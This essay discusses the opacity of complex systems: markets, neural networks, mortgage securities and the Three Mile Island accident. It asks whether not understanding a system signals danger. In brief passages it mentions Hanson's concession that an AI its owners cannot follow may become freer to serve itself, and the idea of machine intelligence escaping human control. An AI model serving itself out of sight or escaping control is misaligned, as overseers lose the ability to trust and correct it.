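# Opacity of complex systems to their participants, and whether not understanding them is a sign of danger

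## What it means for a system to be opaque, and to whom

A system is opaque to a person who cannot find out or follow how it works. Philosophers of science took up the word "opacity" in the 2000s, mainly to discuss computer simulations, and machine learning researchers now use it for programs whose answers even their builders cannot explain. Economists had described a similar condition in markets long before. Some people think that not understanding the systems they depend on is part of living in a large society. Others treat it as a warning sign, and still others think it matters little as long as someone can check the system.

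A shopper buying a woollen coat can read its price and perhaps its country of origin on the label, but could not say how the coat came to exist or why it costs what it does. Adam Smith used the same example in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776). He listed the workers behind a day labourer's coarse coat, including the shepherd, wool sorter, comber, dyer, spinner and weaver, then the merchants and carriers who moved materials between them. He wrote that the number of people with some part in supplying such a labourer "exceeds all computation".

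Suppose a user reports a strange answer from a language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot. An engineer at the company that makes the model can print the exact text the user typed and all the billions of numbers that determine the model's behaviour, and still be unable to say why it gave that answer.

The shopper and the engineer both rely on something they do not understand, but quite a few people worry about the engineer and hardly any about the shopper. Whether that difference makes sense depends on what kind of ignorance each has, and judging that requires some knowledge of how the two systems work.

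### Prices and weights

The coat reaches the shop without anyone directing the whole process, because each person along the way can act on prices. The economist Friedrich Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, explained this with tin. If somebody finds a new use for tin, or a mine closes, tin becomes scarcer and more expensive. A can manufacturer on another continent sees only the higher price and does not need to know which event caused it, because the sensible response to either is to use less tin. Some users switch to a substitute, which raises its price, so its users look for other substitutes, and the adjustment spreads to people who never hear of the mine. Hayek compared them to an engineer watching the hands of a few dials. The facts behind the price, such as which machine is idle this week or which ship has room in its hold, are scattered among individuals, and he thought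 they would be lost if compressed into statistics for a central office. The market works as a whole even though none of its members can "survey the whole field". He did not think the adjustments were perfect, and he expected them to get worse as prices became more rigid.

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on numbers adjusted in training, where an ordinary program follows rules that a person wrote. It consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function to the next layer. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, set out the usual way of finding good weights. The engineers choose starting weights, feed in examples for which they know the right answer, and measure the error with a formula called a loss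 function. An algorithm, usually some version of gradient descent, works out for every weight which direction of change would shrink the error, and moves the weight a little that way. With one weight the arithmetic is easy. Say the network multiplies its input by 0.5, the input is 2 and the right answer is 3. The output is 1 and the squared error is 4. The slope of the error at that point is −8, so with a step size of 0.1 the weight rises by 0.8 to 1.3, the output becomes 2.6, and the squared error falls to 0.16. Training repeats this over a great many examples, with all the weights moving at once, and the engineers then test the result on examples they held back. For a language model the examples come from text, and the right answer is the word or fragment that actually came next. (Companies usually add further rounds of training, which adjust the same weights.)

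A tiny neural network is easy to understand. The perceptron, an ancestor of today's networks, outputs 1 when the weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold, and 0 otherwise. With two binary inputs, weights of 1 and a threshold of 1.5, it computes AND, because the sum exceeds the threshold only when both inputs are 1. With a threshold of 0.5, it computes OR. Larger networks are harder to understand. Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, grants that even a network with billions of weights is fully transparent in a mathematical sense, since every weight can be inspected. But people mostly cannot interpret those numbers in terms of the thing the network is about.

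### A system, a person and a question

A system is opaque to a person, for a particular question, when that person cannot find out or understand what determines the answer. The term means little unless both the person and the question are specified.

The same system can be clear to one person and opaque to another. *Deep opacity in AI* (Müller, 2025) treats opacity as a relation between a system and a person, and grades it by who cannot understand the system. Suppose a bank rejects a credit card application and tells the applicant only that the system decided. Müller calls the opacity "shallow" if the bank could look up the reasons but has chosen not to, and "standard", or "black box", if the bank's own analysts do not know them either. The opacity is "deep" if the analysts could not possibly find out, even with the best efforts of everyone who built the system.

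Whether a system is opaque depends at least as much on the question being asked. Our shopper cannot say why the coat costs 180 dollars but can say whether it is worth that price. The tin market is not opaque to a can manufacturer who only wants to know whether to economise on tin. Duede gives an example from mathematics. Researchers suspected a link between the geometry of knots and an algebraic property called the signature, so they trained a network to predict the signature from geometric measurements. It was right about 78% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. They then identified the three inputs its accuracy depended on most and used them to formulate their own conjecture, to be justified by other means. How the network combined its inputs stayed opaque, but that made no difference to the question of whether the conjecture is true.

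There is a possible objection to including a question in the definition. Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, points out that if a person's own interests decide what is relevant, a process stops being opaque to anyone who does not care about it, which cannot be right. The definition can avoid this problem by fixing the question first, regardless of who is curious about it. A sheep farmer who has never thought about language models still could not find out why one produced a certain sentence. Beisbart also sensibly insists that there has to be some barrier, so a person who could look something up but has not bothered is merely uninformed.

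A participant in a system, such as a buyer, worker or trader, acts inside it and mostly needs to know what to do next. An inspector, such as an auditor, regulator or researcher, examines the system from outside to understand or judge it. The shopper is a participant and the engineer is, for the moment, an inspector. Inspectors do not always see more than participants. Hayek's estate agent, who makes a living from temporary local opportunities, knows things about the property market that no statistical table will ever contain.

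A system can also be opaque to one person without being opaque to everyone. Each step in making the coat has someone who understands it, such as the dyer who knows dyes or the carrier who knows the roads, but nobody understands all the steps. People can still understand the process collectively if each knows a part and has good reason to rely on the others. In a large neural network, even the individual weights seem to have no one who understands them. The exceptions are where interpretability, the research that tries to explain a network's behaviour from its internal workings, has recovered what a piece of the network does.

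### Humphreys's definitions, and what they leave out

Most of the philosophical literature starts from two definitions in Paul Humphreys's *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2009). A process is *epistemically opaque* to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". It is *essentially* epistemically opaque if the person, given their nature, could not know them all. Writing about computer simulations, Humphreys argued that they run so many calculations so fast that no person or team could in practice retrace them. He dated this novelty to the 1940s, when electronic computers first took over the work between a theory and its application. He saw a parallel with large scientific projects in which no single member understands everything, but he thought opacity in computing had very different sources.

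In *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, San Pedro explains that ordinary epistemic opacity can go away as a person learns. A student who is lost in a proof in October may follow every line by March. Essential opacity remains however much the person learns, because its cause is the person's own capacities. San Pedro argues that both kinds come in degrees, but that when opacity is essential, study may reduce what a person does not know about the process only down to a certain point.

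The main obstacle to understanding a complex computer system is its size, not its speed. Creel notes in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* that even the simplest sum on a modern machine runs too fast for anyone to watch, but anyone can check it afterwards from the logs. A person reading one weight a second without sleep would need almost 32 years to get through a billion, and large language models have many billions. Creel adds that a reader who finished might still not see how the steps work together.

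Beisbart bases his main objection on that last point. He imagines a super-scientist, Susan, who knows every relevant computation in a simulation and has checked each one. Under Humphreys's definition, nothing is opaque to her. But she might know that a variable was above 1 at one step, and know the values of all the variables at the previous step, without grasping that the earlier values are the reason for the later one. She might also not know what would have happened if a single calculation had gone wrong. Because Susan can know so much without understanding much of it, Beisbart proposes that a method is opaque to the degree that humans find it difficult to know and to understand why its outcomes arise.

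His example is a British climate model, HadCM3, which projected that the average sea level would rise by 0.44 metres between 1990 and 2100. Knowing why it produced that number, in a thin sense, is not too hard. It requires knowing the starting conditions and the equations for ocean and atmosphere, and having good evidence that the program solves those equations properly. Understanding the result is much harder, because it includes being able to say how the 0.44 would change under a different assumption about clouds, which people cannot infer from the equations. Systems with simple rules can also be hard to understand. A child can learn the rules of Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to their neighbours, but people still find it very hard to understand why its patterns come out as they do.

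The objection looks sound, but it means that almost nothing large is fully transparent on Beisbart's account, so the account is useful only if we take degrees of opacity seriously. It also highlights a difference between climate models and neural networks. Somebody wrote the climate model's equations, so it can be explained in terms of oceans and clouds, but nobody wrote the equivalent for a trained network. Humphreys called this "representational opacity" in later work, which Ratti (2026) reconstructs in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*. The computer builds the network's internal representations, which are implicit and distributed, so a person usually cannot tell what a single unit stands for. As a result, researchers have trouble predicting when a network will use a shortcut, such as sorting medical images into cancer and non-cancer with high accuracy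 by relying on a non-medical mark in the pictures. Ratti still finds Humphreys too pessimistic about science as a whole, since researchers keep control over other important parts of the work.

### Where the opacity comes from

In an influential 2016 article on machine-learning algorithms, Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity. The first is secrecy, where a company or state conceals how a system works. The second is a lack of technical skill, where the code is available but the reader can't understand it. The third is a mismatch between mathematical optimisation over a huge number of dimensions and the scale and style of human reasoning. Disclosure removes secrecy and education remedies a lack of skill, but neither does much about the mismatch.

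Sorting opacity by its source is useful partly because people can pass one source off as another. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, observe that organisations often defend secrecy by citing trade secrets or the risk that people would game a system they understood, and that these concerns can also mask self-serving behaviour by decision-makers. A lender could go further and describe a scoring rule that would fit on a page as "too complex to explain".

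A lack of skill is a limit of the person, and the mismatch can be seen as one too, since a much larger mind might cope. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, argues that some opacity neither arises from such limits nor changes when they do, so they cannot explain it. He calls these cases "agent-neutral" and "agent-independent", and he finds them particularly in simulations and machine learning. A lost record would probably qualify. If a company kept no list of the documents it used to train a model, and has since deleted them, a genius would be no more able than a beginner to say what was in them.

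Opacity can still be treated as a relation between a system and a person when the system is opaque to everyone and the cause lies wholly in the system. In such a case, hiring cleverer inspectors would waste money.

Creel sets aside secrecy and lack of skill to examine only the opacity that skilled people with full access still face, and distinguishes three levels of transparency. *Functional transparency* is knowledge of which algorithm a program carries out, meaning the high-level rules that turn input into output. *Structural transparency* is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm. *Run transparency* is knowledge of what happened in one run of the program, on a particular machine with particular data.

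Problems can arise separately at each level. Climate models collect local fixes that make the program work but have no basis in theory, and after enough of these nobody can state the algorithm. Scientists on the Dark Energy Survey, an astronomy project, computed the same function with two standard software packages, compared the results and found coding errors that other cosmologists had missed. Cosmic rays flip bits in the electronics of telescopes carried by balloons, and inspecting the algorithm or the code would not reveal this. Data can also be at fault. If police arrest some groups more readily than others for the same conduct, a score that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending from past arrests will reflect that difference, and inspecting the algorithm or the code would not reveal it either.

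Creel's main claim is that a system can be transparent in one way without being transparent in another. The neural network is the obvious example. An engineer who has the weights and the input can trace every unit's response through to the final answer, at least in a smaller network, but still does not know how much each unit contributed or why this network succeeds where another fails. Creel concludes that the network lacks functional transparency. Duede applies the same scheme more strictly and finds that it lacks structural transparency too, arguing that nobody can say how the weights carry out an algorithm that nobody can state. The difference seems partly verbal. Both agree that tracing the arithmetic shows that the answer follows but explains little about why.

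### Training and updates

The discussion so far concerns finished programs. Stein and Raidl separate *prediction opacity*, which is not knowing what real-world patterns a trained network has encoded, from *learning opacity*, which is not understanding how its weights developed during training. A network can have learning opacity without prediction opacity. For example, a trained two-input perceptron that computes AND is fully readable even if we don't understand how training produced its weights.

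Learning opacity affects even designers who have full access to the process. Stein and Raidl list "grokking" as one puzzle, in which a network begins to do well on new examples long after it has fitted its training examples. They trace learning opacity to three properties that training shares with complex systems in nature. Small differences in the starting weights can lead to very different results, much as a ball set on the ridge of a roof may roll down either side. Training also involves feedback, because each adjustment changes the weights used to compute the next one. Finally, the path that training takes depends on the training data. Stein and Raidl argue that these properties are so basic to how networks learn that removing them would leave a fundamentally different process, so some of the opacity may be irreducible.

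The sensitivity of a neural network's training to its starting weights is a good reason to doubt that anyone will forecast the exact final weights, but a weaker reason to doubt that people could understand coarser facts, such as how quickly training settles down. Similarly, meteorologists can't forecast the weather for a given day in June ten years ahead, but they know a lot about June weather in general. An engineer who saved the starting weights and the order of the data could presumably rerun the training and get much the same network, but that wouldn't explain the process.

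Deployed systems also change. In *Update Opacity*, Ferrario and Hatherley (2026) develop an idea that Hatherley introduced the year before. *Update opacity* occurs when experts cannot say, on inspection, why the current version of a model gives a different output from the previous version for the same input. For example, a doctor may learn over many months when to trust a diagnostic program and when it tends to raise false alarms. If the supplier then retrains the program, the doctor's habits will still be based on the old version.

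Ferrario and Hatherley describe several ways a software change can be opaque to the doctor using the system. There may be no usable record of the change. If there is one, it may be in technical documentation that a doctor in the middle of acute care has no time to open, or the doctor may read it and not understand it. They propose thresholds to identify changes large enough to affect how far people should rely on the system, since announcing every change would overwhelm users. Prices change far more often than software does, but a buyer can see that the price of tin is different today, while a doctor's screen may look the same after the software changes.

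### Three systems compared

A mortgage-backed security is a third case, alongside the price and the language model. It is a bond whose payments come from a pool of home loans, and it is often divided into slices that absorb losses in a fixed order.

| System | Kind of opacity | To whom, and for which question | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of tin | Scattered knowledge | Participants and inspectors alike: why did it rise by exactly this much? | Inquiry can find one large cause, such as a closed mine; nothing would recover all the small ones |
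| Price of tin | Secrecy | Rivals and regulators: who is buying, and what for? | Reporting rules |
| Mortgage-backed security | Secrecy | Investors: how sound are these particular loans? | Release of the loan files, or an auditor's check of a sample |
| Mortgage-backed security | Lack of skill | Investors who cannot work through the payment rules: who takes the first losses? | Training, or a hired analyst |
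| Mortgage-backed security | Scale | Anyone working by hand: what does this slice pay if one loan in ten fails? | A computer model of the payment rules, which people wrote and can read |
| Language model | Secrecy | Users and outside researchers: what are the weights, and what was in the training data? | Publication, or access for inspectors |
| Language model | Lack of skill | Most users: how does such a program work at all? | Training |
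| Language model | Mismatch with human reasoning (prediction opacity) | Everyone, builders included: why this answer? | Interpretability research, so far only in part |
| Language model | Learning opacity | Everyone, builders included: why did training produce this behaviour? | Perhaps nothing, in full |
| Language model | Update opacity | Users, and often experts: why a different answer from last month's? | Version records and notices reveal that something changed; the reason for the new answer is as hard to find as before |

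The price of tin is opaque in a way that Burrell's list does not include. Nobody is hiding the whole set of causes, and no course of study would teach it, because the facts are spread among too many people. Disclosure would remove much of the security's opacity and rather less of the language model's, but there is no record to disclose for most of the causes of the price.

Opacity also differs from uncertainty about the future. A security would be completely transparent to an investor who had read every loan file and understood every payment rule, but that investor would still not know next year's house prices and could lose money.

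The price of tin and a large language model are both essentially opaque, in Humphreys's stronger sense, because no human being could know every relevant fact behind the price or follow every relevant step in the model. Yet few people worry about the price of tin. His weaker term fits nearly everything people use. A system may be opaque to someone because a lender hides its files, because a buyer never studied finance, because a network is too large to read, or because a price has ten thousand small causes. There is no obvious reason why these kinds of opacity should have the same bearing on risk, and it remains to be shown which of them, if any, is evidence of danger.

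## The case that not understanding the whole is normal

Many economists, and some people who write about AI, think the shopper's position is typical. In any large society, nearly everyone depends on things that nobody fully understands, and those things mostly arrive and work. On this view, people who can't understand a system have learned something about its size but nothing about whether it is dangerous.

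### Pins, coats and tables

*Of the Division of Labor*, the opening chapter of *The Wealth of Nations*, ends with Smith's coat but starts with a pin workshop he had visited. Ten men there divided up the work of drawing, straightening, cutting and pointing the wire, making the heads and fixing them on. Together they could make more than 48,000 pins a day, or 4,800 each. Smith was sure that none of them, working alone and untrained, could have made twenty. A visitor could watch every stage of this work. But trades that supply a whole country employ too many people for one building, so a visitor sees only one branch at a time. Smith thought this was why people had paid less attention to how finely those trades divide their work.

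To show how far back the coat's history goes, he traced the making of one "very simple machine", the shears that the shepherd uses to clip the wool. Making them requires a miner, a furnace builder, a timber feller, a charcoal burner, brick-makers, bricklayers, a millwright, a forger and a smith. The list could go on indefinitely, since other workers had to make the smith's hammer, and they needed tools too.

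Smith attributed the extra output to practice, to the time saved by not switching tasks, and to the machines people invent when they think about one job all day. Each gain comes from concentrating on a small part of the work. So the coat is cheap for much the same reason that the shopper knows so little about it. If every worker had to understand the whole process before joining in, there would be very few coats. This is probably the best point in the case, because it means nobody could remove the ignorance and keep the benefits.

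In *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor*, the philosopher Eric Schliesser connects Smith's passage with Humphreys's idea of epistemic opacity. He points out that Smith needs no theory of markets, because spreading the work over so many people is enough to make the process opaque. Schliesser contrasts the coat with a project that also divided its labour but stayed transparent to someone.

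During the French Revolution, Gaspard de Prony had to produce enormous mathematical tables for the new decimal system, and he borrowed his method from *The Wealth of Nations*. In *Baron De Prony's Description of the Construction of Mathematical Tables*, de Prony wrote that he sorted his workers into three sections. In the first, four or five excellent mathematicians did the analysis and calculated some fundamental numbers. The second had seven or eight calculators who knew some analysis, and the third filled in the tables line by line.

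People can do that last job without knowing what they are computing. The gaps between the squares 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25 are 3, 5, 7 and 9, each 2 more than the one before. Someone who can only add can therefore keep producing squares indefinitely, by adding 2 to the last gap and then adding the result to the last square. Charles Babbage, the English mathematician who designed mechanical calculators, used the squares to explain his engine in *On the economy of machinery and manufactures* (1832). In the same chapter, he discussed de Prony's tables and concluded that an employer who divides up mental work can buy exactly as much skill as each step needs.

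The people adding up the gaps did not understand the tables. But as Schliesser notes, a leading mathematician could in principle check every step, and nobody could do that for the coat. Much of what people are content not to understand is like the tables. For example, a patient may be unable to interpret her own blood test, but a specialist can explain it to her. The claim that not understanding is normal is interesting only for things like the coat, which no specialist understands as a whole.

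### What a tin buyer needs to know

If nobody sees the whole system, something else has to coordinate its parts. The best-known account of how this can happen is Hayek's tin example, in which people use less tin because its price has risen and never learn why it rose.

Hayek argued that people need new plans only when things don't go as expected. A supplier fails to deliver, for example, and someone else has to step in the same day. Even a highly mechanised factory depends on being able to buy roof tiles and stationery when it unexpectedly needs them. Hayek thought national statistics look steady because people constantly make small corrections based on facts they did not have the day before.

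He then explains why a central office could not make the corrections for them. Compiling a statistic means counting different things as if they were the same. A figure for "tin in stock" might add together good tin that could ship tomorrow and poor tin stuck in a port on strike, but the difference matters to a manufacturer who needs tin this week. Much local knowledge is also useless unless someone can act on it at once. Hayek concludes that the decision has to stay with the "man on the spot".

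But the man on the spot knows little about anywhere else. Hayek argues that he can learn enough from prices, because they show how much harder each thing has become to get compared with the other things he could use.

Suppose a mine closes and the price of tin rises by 6 dollars a kilo. For each kilo of tin saved, it would cost a can manufacturer 2 dollars to use a thinner coating, a toy maker 5 dollars to change to plastic, and an electronics firm 20 dollars to replace its solder. The can manufacturer and the toy maker cut back, and the electronics firm doesn't. The cheapest savings happen although nobody has compared the three firms. To get the same result, a central board would need all three figures, which the firms themselves may not have worked out until tin became expensive.

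Hayek adds that even a single mind that knew everything would want something like prices. It would give each resource a number for its importance and adjust its plans a little at a time, because reconsidering the entire economy after every small change would be absurd. He thought that language and much of inherited culture also let people benefit from knowledge they do not have, by following rules they do not understand.

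The argument is strong, but it depends on the sensible response to a shortage being the same whatever caused it. An investor deciding whether to build a factory for tin substitutes needs to know the cause. A strike may be over in a month, while an exhausted mine will not refill, and today's price may be the same in both cases. Prices also leave out some things that matter a great deal to other people. If a mine poisons a river and pays nothing for it, the buyer of cheap tin has no reason to find out. So a participant can safely remain ignorant when the signal includes whatever bears on the decision, and somebody needs a reason to think it does.

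### Predicting patterns

Hayek later extended the argument from participants to the scientists who study them. In *The theory of complex phenomena* (1964), he argued that when phenomena are complex enough, researchers should try to predict patterns instead of particular events. For example, an economist can predict that after a tin mine closes, tin users will economise and the price of substitutes will rise, but not which can manufacturer will change its coating in March.

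The drawback is that a prediction about a general pattern is harder to refute than a prediction about a date and a number, and the philosopher Karl Popper wanted theories that observation could refute. Hayek accepted this drawback because he thought that insisting on precise predictions would leave scientists with very little to say about complex things. Scheall, in *Lesser Degrees of Explanation*, finds a further limit in Hayek's methodology. The data may be impossible to collect, but the theory may also be incomplete, so that even someone with all the data could not work out a full explanation.

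If Hayek is right, the inspector's ignorance is as ordinary as the participant's, and an inspector can still know useful things. But he did not think that watching outward patterns was always enough. In an introduction to a reprint of the 1964 essay, Moldoveanu points to Hayek's argument that people can learn little from statistics on how a population of computers behaves without access to the code that runs on them. This argument counts against using his essay to show that we need not look inside a neural network.

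Hayek regarded ignorance as normal, but he also thought that people could do serious damage by acting as though they had overcome it. In his 1974 Nobel lecture, he discussed the belief that governments can guarantee full employment by keeping total spending high enough. He said this was perhaps the only theory of unemployment with strong quantitative evidence behind it, but he considered it false and very harmful to act on. Economists still argue about whether he was right.

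### The pencil and the forest

The most popular version of the argument is *I, Pencil* (Read, 1958), an essay written in the voice of a pencil. Read traced an ordinary American pencil back to cedar from Oregon and northern California, graphite from Ceylon, clay from Mississippi and pumice from Italy. American factories made about 1.5 billion pencils a year, yet according to Read no single person knew how to make one. The president of the pencil company had only a small part of the knowledge, and some of the people who contributed had never seen a pencil.

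Read founded the Foundation for Economic Education, which campaigns for free markets, and he drew much broader conclusions from the pencil than Hayek drew from tin. He argued that since nobody directs the making of pencils, nobody needs to direct mail delivery either, and that the law should simply remove obstacles and leave "all creative energies uninhibited".

The economist John Quiggin (2011), in *I Pencil: A product of the mixed economy*, retraces the same family tree and finds government involvement throughout. The cedar probably grew in a public forest, which existed because politicians around 1900 doubted that private owners would leave enough timber for later generations. Most of the workers learned to read in public schools. The logs travelled on a railway network that Congress had helped create. The pencil's inventor held a patent, a temporary monopoly granted by the state. The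 pencil company also came to belong to a conglomerate whose managers direct the work of more than 20,000 employees instead of leaving it to the market.

Quiggin grants that markets can organise very complex production, but he doesn't think a wise planner organised the rest. Loggers, developers and environmentalists fight over public forests, and governments that tried to forecast which skills the economy would need have consistently failed. One reader commented on the post that Read had never denied that people direct parts of the process, or that governments provide the background. That seems an accurate reading of most of Read's essay, though it is hard to reconcile with his conclusion.

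Quiggin's reply is consistent with the claim that nobody understands pencils as a whole, since nobody at the Forest Service did either. But some people had studied one essential part, the future supply of timber, because they expected it to go wrong if left to itself. (Smith had a similar condition in mind, since he expected the division of labour to spread wealth to everyone "in a well-governed society".) Pencil production may have continued because nobody needs to understand the whole, or because enough people were watching the parts most likely to fail. We cannot tell from the pencil alone how much each contributed.

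The first reader to comment on Quiggin's post jokingly suggested a sequel, "I, Residential Mortgage-backed Security". The essay could be written in the same tone of wonder, since thousands of people who never met each contributed a little to such a bond and none of them understood all of it. But it would inspire less faith, because its story would end in the 2008 financial crisis.

### Only the survivors

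Coat making, pencil making and the tin trade have all survived. People who want an example of a system nobody understands will naturally pick one they can see working. If a hundred such systems start up and sixty collapse within a generation, a later observer sees only the forty that still work. To learn whether the lack of understanding mattered, the observer would need to know about the sixty, and also how often systems that somebody did understand collapsed over the same period. Smith, Hayek and Read do not attempt that comparison.

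Quiggin also says that a form of organisation can exist and function without being the best available. Hayek had anticipated this, and denied believing that the ideal system had grown up by itself. He claimed that people had stumbled on the price system before they understood it, and that nobody had managed to design an alternative that kept certain features even its critics valued, such as people's freedom to choose what they do.

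A defender could reply that survival is a kind of test. The tin trade has come through closed mines, wars and changes in technology, and a serious hidden weakness would probably have shown by now. This is a good reason to be relaxed about the tin trade, but it depends on the trade's long record, which a new system lacks even if it closely resembles the tin trade in other ways.

A long record without a disaster is also weak evidence that a system is safe from rare ones. A system with a 1% chance of catastrophe each year has about a 60% chance of going fifty years without one (0.99^50 ≈ 0.605).

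Smith and Hayek refute the claim that a system nobody understands is bound to fail. One working coat trade is enough for that, and they have many other examples. But a more cautious critic could accept every one of them and still think that such systems fail more often than others, or fail worse. Most people with a cough have nothing more serious than a cold, yet a doctor still listens to the patient's chest. Similarly, incomprehension can still be evidence of danger even though it often goes with good results, and the stories of the coat and the pencil don't show how strong that evidence is.

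### Older monsters

The political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi (2023) apply this line of thought to AI in *Behold the AI shoggoth*, an essay for The Economist. They start from a popular internet drawing of a language model as a shoggoth, a shapeless monster from H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories, hiding behind a friendly mask. Lovecraft's shoggoths were artificial servants that rebelled, and people in the technology industry use the picture to express their fear that something alien lies behind the chatbot. Farrell and Shalizi accept the picture but argue that markets and bureaucracies are much older monsters of a similar kind.

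Farrell (2023), in *Shoggoths amongst us*, argues at greater length that each of these systems takes more human knowledge than any one person could hold and reduces it to something usable. Prices do this in markets, as Hayek described, and officials do it by fitting complicated lives into categories on a form. Opinion polls do something similar for voters' views, and language models for a huge quantity of text. All of them lose detail, though Farrell suspects that prices and polls may lose more than language models. He wonders whether language models could pass on some of the local knowledge that prices leave out.

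If this is right, people have depended for a century or two on systems too large for anyone to understand, and language models are not the first. Farrell thinks that anyone who properly understands this will stop worrying about the Singularity, the predicted moment when machine intelligence escapes human control, because its equivalent already happened with the Industrial Revolution.

Farrell calls older systems such as markets "terrifying" and says that they are monstrous in some respects as well as extraordinarily useful. He is thinking of people who lose their jobs to distant economic changes, or who get stuck in an official process that nobody can explain to them. He expects language models to do the kinds of harm that markets and bureaucracies already do, though he rejects the idea that the models will rise up in anger.

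Farrell also mentions a difference between bureaucracies and language models. A patient person can in principle follow the paper trail of an official decision and make a reasonable guess at why it was made. The way a language model weighs its inputs was, when he wrote, "effectively incomprehensible". Shalizi added another difference in a note on his website, *On Shoggothim* (2023). Language models draw on things that people have written, whereas people themselves do the work of markets and states.

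In 2025 Farrell and Shalizi developed the comparison with the psychologist Alison Gopnik and the social scientist James Evans. The four argue that large models are cultural and social technologies, like libraries, languages, markets and bureaucracies, and that it is a mistake to see them as agents in the making, with goals of their own. Someone who accepts this will worry less about whether a model has hidden goals, and more about what its summaries leave out and who loses as a result. A model can still do harm on this view, just as a library catalogue with a hidden bias can mislead everyone who uses it.

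The economist Robin Hanson is more openly reassuring. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (Quillette, 2023), he opposed a petition for a six-month pause in AI research. He attributed the alarm partly to prejudice against artificial minds and partly to ignorance of what future AI will be like, writing that our fears "expand to fill the vacuum left by our lack of knowledge".

This is plausible as psychology, and it may explain why so few people worry about the coat. Shoppers have bought plenty of coats without coming to harm, so they don't have to guess whether a coat is dangerous. But explaining why people are afraid does not settle whether they are right to be. Ignorance can also lead to complacency, and someone who knew nothing about a new drug would have no more reason to be calm than to panic.

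Hanson has other grounds, since he expects progress to be mostly gradual, with many competing suppliers. He says that AI makers monitor and test their systems in great detail because testing is cheap and they are liable for the damage. He would extend liability law, perhaps with compulsory insurance, to cases where outsiders would suffer most. He also concedes that an AI whose work its owners cannot easily follow may become freer to serve itself, as human employees sometimes do. These points are sensible, but they make customers' safety depend on companies actually doing the tests and on the tests finding the problems that matter, whereas Hayek's tin user can act on the price without anyone having inspected the tin market.

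## The case that not understanding is a warning

Some people who treat incomprehension as a danger sign are thinking of systems like nuclear reactors, where an operator who makes a mistake may not get another try. A tin buyer who misjudges the market, by contrast, usually loses some money and tries again next month. Others worry more about software or neural networks, and the reasons people give differ enough that some could be right and others wrong.

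### Three Mile Island

The sociologist Charles Perrow wrote a paper for the presidential commission on the accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. He wrote about the accident again in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981) and built a theory on it in his book *Normal Accidents* (1984).

The plant's reactor heated water in a sealed loop under high pressure. This water passed its heat to a second loop, where water boiled into steam that drove a turbine. If the second loop stopped carrying heat away, the reactor would overheat.

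On 28 March 1979, the pumps in the second loop stopped. A leak of perhaps a cup of water had probably set off a false signal, according to Ohio University's *Book Review* of *Normal Accidents*. Emergency pumps started as they should, but they had no effect because maintenance workers had closed the valves on the emergency pipes two days earlier and not reopened them. A repair tag hung over one of the two lights that could have shown that the valves were closed. The operators confirmed that the pumps were running but did not discover the closed valves for eight minutes.

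Meanwhile, pressure in the reactor rose, and a relief valve opened to release it. The reactor shut itself down within seconds, but nuclear fuel keeps producing heat for days after the chain reaction stops. The valve should have closed once the pressure dropped, 13 seconds after the pumps stopped, but it stuck open. The indicator in the control room showed it as closed because it registered only the signal telling the valve to close. Over 140 minutes, the reactor lost about a third of its cooling water through the valve.

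No instrument directly measured the water level in the core, so the operators had to infer it from other readings, which seemed to conflict. Pressure in the core was low, as if water were escaping. But the level in the pressuriser, a tank that normally holds a cushion of steam to absorb shocks in the pipes, was high and rising, as if there were too much water. The operators had learned in training not to let that tank fill, because pipes could then break. So they cut the emergency flow of cold water into the core by about half, which made the accident worse.

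Several other signs pointed to a leak, but each had an innocent explanation. The drain pipe from the relief valve was a poor guide because the valve had been leaking for weeks. After about half an hour, the water leaving the core was hotter than 700°F, the limit of its thermometers. The operators assumed that the instruments had failed, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Accidents*. When hydrogen later exploded inside the building, they blamed the sudden jump in pressure on a faulty instrument too. This was a reasonable guess, since some instruments really were malfunctioning. So many alarms were going off that the operators had to silence some, and at one point the computer's printed log was an hour and a half behind.

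More than half the core melted. Perrow thinks all of it might have melted if someone who arrived about two hours into the accident had not seen what was wrong.

He counts four failures: the stopped pumps, the closed valves, the stuck relief valve and the misleading indicator. Three of them had happened before, and he argues that the operators could easily have dealt with any one of the four alone. The plant had recently added the indicator to improve safety after an earlier failure of the relief valve.

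### When a system will not wait

Perrow attributes accidents like this to two properties of the system. A system has *interactive complexity* when its parts can affect one another in unplanned ways that operators cannot see or quickly understand. It has *tight coupling* when one process follows another so fast or so rigidly that nobody can stop a fault from passing between them.

In *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia entry, Perrow lists typical features of complex systems and tightly coupled ones. Complex systems have "limited understanding," feedback loops, controls that affect several things at once, and instruments that give only indirect information. In tightly coupled systems, work cannot pause, the steps have a fixed order, and there are few spare supplies or substitutes. He then sorts familiar systems into a chart.

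| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dams, rail transport | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft, space missions |
| **Loose coupling** | Assembly lines, post offices | Universities, research firms |

A broken machine halfway along an assembly line will not have some strange effect on a machine at the end. A chemical plant can surprise its operators more easily, for example because it uses waste heat from one stage to warm another. When a dam gives way, everyone understands what is happening but nobody can stop it. A university is full of unexpected interactions, but if a lecturer falls ill, the department can find a replacement or move the class.

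Perrow thinks that systems with both complex interactions and tight coupling will eventually have serious accidents, however hard people try to prevent them. He calls these accidents "normal" because they are inevitable, even if rare. Adding safety devices may not help much, since they are more parts that can interact. He would abandon some of these systems and redesign others. Air traffic control, for instance, became less tightly coupled once controllers could keep planes apart on narrow routes.

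Perrow also doubts that an organisation can combine the two kinds of control such a system needs. Hayek wanted to leave decisions to the man on the spot, and Perrow agrees where interactions are complex, because only the people close to the equipment can make sense of an odd combination of small faults. But tight coupling requires fast, coordinated orders from someone who can see the whole system.

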